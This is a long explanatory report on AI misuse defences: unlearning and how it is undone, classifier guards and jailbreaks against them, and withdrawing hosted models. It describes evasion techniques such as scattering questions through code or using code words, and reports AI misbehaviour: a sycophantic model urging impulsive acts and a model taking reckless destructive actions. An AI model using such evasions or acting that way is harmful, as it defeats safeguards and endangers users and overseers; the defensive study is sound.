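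The random target works because later layers have trouble using unusually large activations. An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. The team then found that the effect came from the size of the activations rather than their direction, so it switched to random numbers.

The table gives accuracy before and after RMU on three open-weight models. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the last two rows show results for two of its subjects.

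| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

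RMU lowered the models' scores on hazardous knowledge nearly to the level of guessing, while their general knowledge scores fell by only one or two points. It was much less precise on closely related subjects, and two of the models lost essentially all their knowledge of introductory virology, which a nursing student might reasonably ask about.

The unlearned models also resisted some attacks. An automated jailbreak needed fewer than 50 steps to get hazardous answers from the original Yi model. The unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, and simple classifiers trained to read the answers from its activations did barely better than chance.

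However, gibberish is a poor response to a legitimate question. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a related problem in which words from the forget set become triggers that worsen the model's answer when they appear in an otherwise harmless question.

### Is the knowledge hidden or gone?

A low score can mean that the weights no longer contain the information, or that the information is still there but the model no longer uses it. Li and colleagues had reason to suspect the second, since RMU changes only three layers. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. But the fine-tuning might have taught the model the material again, so this result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

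Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. Their standard for removal is strict. If a fact can't be worked out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, it has been removed only if the unlearned weights would look the same whichever year is correct. In symbols, this is I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the correct answer and I is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

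Nobody can calculate how much unlearned information remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They made a model unlearn a set of facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They then retrained the model on 628 of those facts and tested it on 157 others. If retraining on the first group also brings back the second, the second must have stayed in the weights, because the model couldn't have learned it from the first.

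One test applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 with eight billion weights: gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains on wrong answers. The facts to be forgotten came from historical dates, MMLU and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. It still recovered most of the forgotten dates when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%.

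A control experiment supports the method. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen them. It got at most 31.2% of the held-out birthdays right, so retraining doesn't create much knowledge that wasn't there. In another check, they hid the birthdays in a model by teaching them using only the first half of its layers and then unlearning them using only the second half, which left the information in place. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning and returned to 83% after retraining.

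The one encouraging result also came from the birthdays. When a model had learned them through ordinary fine-tuning, gradient difference and training on wrong answers seemed to remove most of them. The recovery rate was below 35%, compared with about 25% for guessing alone. RMU still failed. Knowledge that entered a model late may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, though this was a single dataset. Because most dangerous knowledge comes from pretraining, researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just added can overestimate how well it works.

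Recovery doesn't require data about the forgotten subject either. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) briefly fine-tuned a copy of Zephyr that had undergone unlearning with RMU. They used only a few unrelated examples, and the model regained most of its accuracy on WMDP biology. They also used direct preference optimisation to train a copy of Zephyr to refuse the same hazardous questions. Unlearning hid the answers better from tools that read a model's intermediate layers, but the team otherwise found little reason to prefer it to refusal training.

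*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can accidentally undo unlearning. A company that adapts an unlearned model to summarise contracts could restore its knowledge of virology without noticing, because nobody there would think to test for it.

### Compression can undo unlearning

Removed knowledge can sometimes return even without fine-tuning. People often compress open-weight models to fit them on cheaper machines, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Zhang and colleagues found that models made with several common unlearning methods kept an average of 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed, but that this rose to 83% after compression to four bits per weight.

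Quantisation can undo unlearning because it rounds the weights. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each weight moves to the nearest of 16 levels. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the levels are 25 apart. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33. Both round to 25, so the compressed weight is the same as if unlearning had never happened. With eight bits, the levels are about 1.6 apart, and the two weights round to different values. This is why eight-bit compression had little effect in the experiments.

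Unlearning is especially vulnerable to rounding because researchers keep its changes small to protect the model's other abilities, and the smallest changes are the most likely to be lost. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate, which controls the size of each update, of 0.00001, one-thirtieth of Meta's peak rate for Llama 3 8B.

Zhang and colleagues tried making larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted material. After compression, a model treated with one method had gone back to reciting much of the Harry Potter novels, scoring 66 out of 100 for word-for-word recall. With the larger changes, the score was zero. But the model's score for related knowledge it should have kept fell from 57 to 46 even before compression. Another model's accuracy on a truthfulness test dropped from 35% to almost zero.

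The main experiments used news and novels that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, so they don't show how much weapons knowledge would return after compression. RMU did no better on the novels. Before compression, the model treated with RMU reproduced little of the text, but the settings used had also erased knowledge it was meant to keep. After compression, it reproduced about half as much of the text as the original model.

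A developer can catch this fault by compressing the unlearned model and testing the result before release. OpenAI already distributes gpt-oss-120b in compressed form, at about 4.5 bits per weight, judging by its file size. But other people also make compressed versions of popular models, often within days, and the developer can't test them all.

### What has changed since 2024

Later work has improved unlearning methods but has not solved the problem. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes a variant of RMU that better resists relearning, but describes the causes of relearning as still poorly understood. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) offers a partial explanation, citing a finding by Du and colleagues (2025) that post-training largely preserves the places where a model stores its facts. If so, a short course of unlearning probably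 changes how the model retrieves facts but leaves most of them stored.

The newer methods are vulnerable to different attacks. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes attempts to undo unlearning by removing a single direction from a model's internal activity. This substantially raised the WMDP biology scores of models treated with RMU or a newer variant, and recovered 64% of the accuracy lost through negative preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that trains only on answers to avoid. It had no confirmed effect on models treated with gradient difference. But gradient difference failed Deeb and Roger's retraining test, so surviving one kind of attack is weak evidence that the information is gone.

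A forget set has to cover every harmful topic, which is hardly possible for a general model. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) instead proposes listing what the model should keep and making it forget everything else. This could suit a model with one narrow job, such as answering questions about a company's products. For a general assistant, the list of things to keep would be as hard to write as the list of things to forget.

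### Training a new model on the old one's answers

The most promising result so far comes from distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of large models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a student trained from scratch on the outputs of an unlearned teacher learns the abilities the teacher still displays, but mostly not the knowledge that unlearning suppressed without removing.

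The researchers first asked whether making a model behave as if it had never learned something would be enough to remove the knowledge. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean text. A second model of the same design was trained only on the English text, so it never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. Judging by its answers, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean.

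When the team then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A separate experiment, in which models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division, gave similar results. Unlearning is so hard to judge from a model's answers because two models can give the same answers and still differ greatly in what a little training will bring out.

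A developer doesn't have an ideal teacher that never saw the dangerous material, so Lee and colleagues next used teachers made with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. Students trained from scratch on these teachers resisted relearning much better than the teachers did, and in some cases were nearly as resistant as a model never trained on the unwanted material. The quality of the teacher mattered. In arithmetic, RMU left a teacher with only 62% accuracy on the problems it should still have been able to solve, and its student was less resistant than the others.

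Training a student from scratch is expensive. To reduce the cost, the team started from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead:

θ′ = (1 − a)·θ + a·b·N

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, b sets the strength of the noise, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy. When a is 0, nothing changes. When a and b are both 1, the copy starts out completely random. The developer then trains the damaged copy on the unlearned model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the material to be kept. More damage makes this repair take longer and makes the unlearned knowledge harder to bring back.

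At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. For a developer with trillions of tokens of unlabelled text, the saving in labelling may matter more than the saving in computing.

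The results on dangerous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method, with a = 0.25 and no noise, to Google's two-billion-weight Gemma 2. The model became more resistant to relearning WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods balanced the two about as well. The team repaired the model with text equal to only 0.015% of its original pretraining data, and believes that a developer with more text would do better. That is plausible but has not been tested on a model as large as the leading ones.

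A developer who does this has, in effect, made a new model. If the original pretraining run cost $100 million in computing, the strongest version of the method would cost $60 million to $80 million, far more than a safety patch. Its weights differ throughout from the original's, so the developer has to test the new model again and persuade people to switch to it. The method makes most sense when a developer already plans to distil a model, because unlearning first adds little to the cost. It could then keep dangerous knowledge out of the developer's next small model, though it wouldn't remove that knowledge from existing copies of the current one.

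### Can a model work out what it has forgotten?

Barez and colleagues argue that even if a method removed every targeted fact, a capable model might still recover the dangerous ability by combining harmless information it had kept. A model that has lost one route for making a toxic chemical still contains general information about how reactions work, and it may find another route. The developer could remove the underlying chemistry too, but then the model would be useless to chemists. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes the same point about high-school chemistry, which contributes to some dangerous projects but which no sensible developer would delete.

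Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions for WMDP but didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge from models, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify losing that knowledge. They also warn that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers, since both need to know how attacks work.

The objection gets stronger as models get better at reasoning, and the standard tests largely don't address it. WMDP tests knowledge of facts, so it doesn't measure how well a model could plan around a missing one. Deeb and Roger's test deliberately uses facts that nobody could infer, and they say it doesn't cover skills such as programming. A model could pass both tests and still work out something dangerous. It could also look the information up, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the relevant text when given it.

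Still, a great deal of dangerous knowledge is hard to deduce. Someone who understands how viruses replicate can't work out from that alone which of several published protocols fails in practice, or why. Rediscovering such details takes time, equipment and expertise, and many people who would ask a chatbot for help have none of these. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety doesn't strictly require complete removal. It may be enough to make the information very hard to get.

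How well unlearning keeps dangerous knowledge from users depends on who holds the weights. With an open-weight model, one competent person can restore the knowledge and publish the restored model for anyone to download. Some developers train models to resist such changes, but standard unlearning offers little protection against them. Users of a hosted model can't compress or alter its weights unless the provider lets them fine-tune it, so they have to find a prompt that elicits the knowledge. Li and colleagues designed RMU for hosted models, and they suggest that providers give the public the unlearned version and let vetted virologists and security researchers use the original.

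A provider that controls the servers may not need to change the model's weights. *K-Bench* (2026) evaluates 13 unlearning methods on AI agents, including several that leave the weights unchanged and act while the model runs, by corrupting the prompt, filtering the model's reasoning or editing its internal activity. These methods preserve the model's general abilities, but the knowledge may remain intact in the weights.

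## Can filters around a model take the place of changes inside it?

Filters can largely take the place of changes inside a hosted model when the aim is to stop users from getting dangerous help. In one of Anthropic's tests, filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%. The company can also revise its filters without retraining the model. But filters aimed at misuse do little about a model's own misconduct, and they offer no protection once someone else runs the weights.

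### From request to response

A guard can act at several points. Before the model starts to answer, an input classifier estimates how likely the request is to be harmful, and the guard blocks the request if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier that makes a new estimate after every token, so it can stop an answer mid-sentence. Checking only finished answers would make every user wait for the whole text.

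A filter can pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement for the two products in June 2026, explains that Claude Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5's classifiers detect certain kinds of request, including those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The app tells the user when this happens. Software that calls Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal and a reason, unless its developer has turned on the handover to Opus 4.8.

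A provider can also look for misuse after the model has answered. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Fable 5 assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. The assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other checks had not found.

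### Training a guard from written rules

Sharma and colleagues begin with a list of plain-language rules, which they call a constitution and which is separate from Claude's own. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The team then translates and paraphrases these examples, combines them with known jailbreaks, and has a model invent new attacks. They add ordinary harmless text and train language models to tell harmful text from harmless text. To cover a new danger, a developer edits the rules and repeats the process.

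Training the output classifier is harder, because each label describes a complete answer and the classifier has to judge an unfinished one. It minimises

L = λ·L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_t), over the tokens t of an answer

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate after token t. BCE is −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so it penalises confident mistakes most. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. During training, p_t gradually changes from the latest estimate to the highest estimate so far. Using the highest estimate matches how the guard works in use, since it can't resume an answer it has cut off.

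Anthropic first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all questions in a field. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports described a method that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

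The team then trained smaller classifiers with a much longer list of harmless categories and tested them on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, in styles excluded from training. Claude's own safety training stopped 14% of the attempts, and Claude with the classifiers stopped more than 95%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

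Another comparison tests more directly whether a guard can replace training. On a sample of prompts from the human testers, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16%. Safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and also adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The testers had written these prompts to get past a guarded model, and many disguised their questions so thoroughly that even the model with no safety training gave little harmful detail.

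### Cheaper checks inside the model

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around the earlier design. An attacker could scatter a harmful question through a piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, so that the input classifier detected only fragments. An attacker could also tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless when a classifier checked it without the request. These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. But the difference between those two scores suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

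The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust than the earlier pair of classifiers but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, the team put a lighter classifier in front of it, which reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. The lighter classifier's false alarms matter little, because the exchange classifier checks them before the guard blocks anything.

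The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's own activations:

p_t = σ(w·a_t + b)

The vector a_t holds the activations at token t from every layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. As before, σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion weights would take about eight billion.

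A single odd token could set off such a probe, so the team trained it on the average score over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −3 each, the odd token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of −2.3 gives 9%. The training also puts most weight on the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. Without that, the probe would learn to give high scores to the harmless opening of every answer that later turned harmful.

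In the version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the guard combines the two scores. The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of the target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Guard | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real requests refused |
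|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and the refusal rates are low. The ranking by robustness is less certain, because the last three rows are based on two, five and one serious jailbreaks, and differences that small could be chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

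### Where to set the threshold

Even a very low false-positive rate can mean that most of the requests a guard blocks are harmless, because harmful requests are rare. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the guard catches and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake, then

share of blocked requests that are harmful = h·t / (h·t + (1 − h)·f)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service gets ten million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. If the guard blocks only requests that show strong evidence of harm, it catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. At a more cautious threshold, it catches 99% of the harmful requests but blocks 2% of the harmless ones.

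| | Strict threshold | Cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 1,000 | 950 | 990 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 9,999,000 | 9,999 | 199,980 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 8.7% | 0.5% |

At the strict threshold, the guard blocks more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one. Moving to the cautious threshold stops 40 more harmful requests a day but also blocks about 190,000 more harmless ones, or about 4,750 for each additional harmful request stopped. That would be far too many if the guard were only meant to stop rude jokes, but it could be reasonable if any of the 40 might help someone make a biological weapon.

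Anthropic set the guard for Fable 5 to block some requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published as Anthropic ended a suspension of the model that June, calls this extra caution a "safety margin". Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), low-risk dual uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. The guard should block the first two groups and allow the last. The margin falls mostly in the low-risk group, much of which the guard blocks even though Anthropic would rather allow it.

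A wide margin also makes small jailbreaks less useful. A trick that gets a request slightly past the threshold usually unlocks something in the margin, such as finding a flaw that other models can also find, and leaves the dangerous abilities blocked. Anthropic judged that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

At launch, the safeguards switched users to a weaker model, Opus, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users were affected much more because almost any question about biology triggered the switch. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the safeguards triggered too often, but still defended the decision to use them in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic would not have released the model to the public without a guard, so users would have had Opus all the time.

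Anthropic narrowed the biology guard on August 7, about two months after launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new classifier triggered about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model over biology. Fable 5 could now help users understand symptoms or lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for harmful and dual-use requests, and says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on them.

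A better classifier can also improve both sides of the trade-off. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was better at cyberattacks, yet the updated classifier produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with all its guards in place. Mythos 5 had some guards lifted and went only to vetted organisations, initially those that defend widely used software. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry guards off and the cybersecurity guard on.

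The products perform very differently where the guard applies. In a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The guard in Fable 5 hands such work to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's users get roughly the weaker model's performance. In another test, of attacking the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the guard flagged 407 of 410 attempts. It flagged them after an average of 27 turns (rounds of action by the model), so the model could do some of the work before it was flagged.

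A guard around the model avoids the main drawback of unlearning, which is that every user loses harmless related knowledge. With a guard, Anthropic can withhold an ability from the public and still sell it to people who defend hospitals or power grids. A guard can also still work when a jailbreak gets past the model's own refusals. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic made this point in reply to a researcher who had shared apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5.

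But filters leave the dangerous ability in the weights. Anthropic's system card acknowledges that a sophisticated state that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Successful unlearning would make a stolen model less dangerous, but the methods tested so far would probably not delay a state for long.

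The two products also share any faults in the model's behaviour. The system card reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, while its internal activity indicated that it was aware of crossing a line. A guard trained to recognise requests for malware would not be expected to flag an agent that deletes the wrong files during an ordinary task. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could write rules to cover misalignment too. A guard using those rules would have to judge whether the user wanted an action, which is often harder than recognising a dangerous subject.

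### Small pieces and double uses

An attacker can split a dangerous project into requests that each look harmless. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a guard may still help. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a process, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the details for ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Assuming independence overstates the guard's protection, because an attacker who finds a disguise that works for one step will try it on the next. The tests therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

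Anthropic tested splitting on Fable 5 with an automated attacker built from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training. The attacker could break a hacking task into pieces, work through up to 400 turns and go back whenever the guard blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 73% for Opus 4.7 and 57% for Opus 4.8 with their usual safeguards.

Human experts did better. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks. Anthropic expects the guard to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect, and plans to update it quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

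That plan depends on noticing attacks, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and looks for patterns across many requests. This should catch some split-up projects that would be missed by checking each request separately. It won't catch an attacker who takes the innocent-looking pieces to another company's model and brings only the hardest step to Fable 5. The guard then has to recognise the danger from that step alone.

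Dual-use requests are harder still, because the text may not show whether the purpose is good or bad. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A security tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit. Anthropic has responded with programmes that verify who is asking and loosen safeguards for professionals. These programmes help people whose employer can vouch for them more than they help students or amateurs who find flaws in free software.

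### Guards for open-weight models

Developers also publish guards that anyone can download. *AprielGuard* (2025) introduces one and compares it with several others. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights and checks both text and images. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion weights and has no built-in rules, so each user has to write a policy for it. *RePolicy* (2026) groups Llama Guard with Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and WildGuard as guards that moderate conversations using preset categories.

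Whoever runs the model has to install the guard, pay for the extra computing and decide what happens when it flags something. Llama Guard 4 is larger than many of the models it might protect. Newer guards are easier to run. *RealGuard* (2026) reports decisions in 27 to 57 milliseconds, at least 12 times as fast as an earlier guard that writes out its reasoning. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) offers a guard for 119 languages that companies can run on their own machines.

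Speed is easier to measure than accuracy, because what counts as unsafe varies between test sets. The score for gpt-oss-safeguard also depends on the policy testers give it. The AprielGuard researchers wrote their own policy, while *CourtGuard* (2026) used one from the industry group MLCommons, so their results for the same model measure different things. A company that depends on a guard should therefore test it on the company's own rules and its users' requests.

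A well-meaning company can benefit a lot from these tools, but someone intent on misuse can choose not to install them. Leaving out a separate guard takes no technical work, whereas removing a model's refusals takes at least a little. The share of malicious users' copies that have a guard (the *u* in the formula for protected use) is therefore close to zero.

Hosting companies could change that for part of the market by putting a guard in front of every model they rent out. This would protect the service as Anthropic's guard protects Fable 5, and it would also cover descendants that the host runs. It would not cover copies on private machines.

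### Trusting the host

Users of a service with safeguards depend on its provider to tell them what the safeguards do. When Fable 5 launched, it had a safeguard against people using it to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic feared that such use would speed up AI development by companies with weaker protections. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that users would not be told when this safeguard was acting on their requests. It would make the model less effective at such work, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

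While the safeguard was hidden, a researcher whose work it affected could have mistaken the result for the model's real ability. Anthropic dropped the hidden version within two days of launch. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go to an Opus model, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests do, and the app notifies the user.

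## What happens when access to a hosted model is withdrawn?

Withdrawing a hosted model is the most thorough fix available after release. A provider can end all use of the model on its servers within about a day, including use of customers' fine-tuned versions. But this also ends every harmless use, and it doesn't remove anything the model has already produced. In June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks because of a jailbreak that it considered minor but the White House considered serious.

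### From restrictions to shutdown

A host can do a lot before it turns a model off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the methods companies use to respond to cyberattacks and describes five kinds of step.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban particular accounts, or serve only an approved list |
| Limit the amount of use | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
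| Restrict features | Filter outputs, stop customers from fine-tuning the model, limit how independently it can act |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, power it off, or delete it |

A host can withdraw a model from some customers and keep it available to others. If someone used the model to design a dangerous pathogen, for example, the host could keep serving customers whose safety depends on it and move everyone else to an older model until it had fixed the problem.

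Much of the paper's advice is about preparation. A company should decide in advance what evidence will trigger each step and who can order it. The paper suggests that this authority could be shared, as at Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Customers need a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and their contracts should let the company restrict the model.

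O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected a model to become harder to shut down as customers came to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before many products had been built on either. A company that shuts down an established model may break its customers' products and lose those customers to a less careful competitor.

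Developers have since adopted parts of this approach. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) made the same steps part of a broader safety plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment in nine developers' policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its API documentation, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to give less notice for safety reasons. Still, when the Fable 5 jailbreak came to light, companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

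### Going back a version

The easiest kind of withdrawal is replacing a faulty update with the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

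The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before release, the update did well on the company's standard tests. The small group of users who tried it also liked it, unsurprisingly, since the model had learned to please users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead.

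OpenAI could roll back quickly partly because it didn't have to understand the fault first. It was still investigating the causes after restoring the old version. But a rollback needs an earlier version that is good enough to use, and it doesn't fix a fault that both versions share.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 was a new model, so Anthropic had no earlier version of it to restore. The company released it on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the less guarded version for vetted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its cybersecurity guard. The model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

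Accounts of the next few days differ. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with the administration that the bypass was narrow. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard about a national security threat before then. White House officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort.

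The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone but kept its other models running. The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in public use.

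Export controls were poorly suited to the problem because they are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, and a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that Anthropic had vetted, even though the reported bypass was of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic fixed the reported flaw by training a new classifier, in consultation with the government and Amazon. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily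 strong.

Access came back in stages. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again from July 1. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks.

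### What the suspension cost

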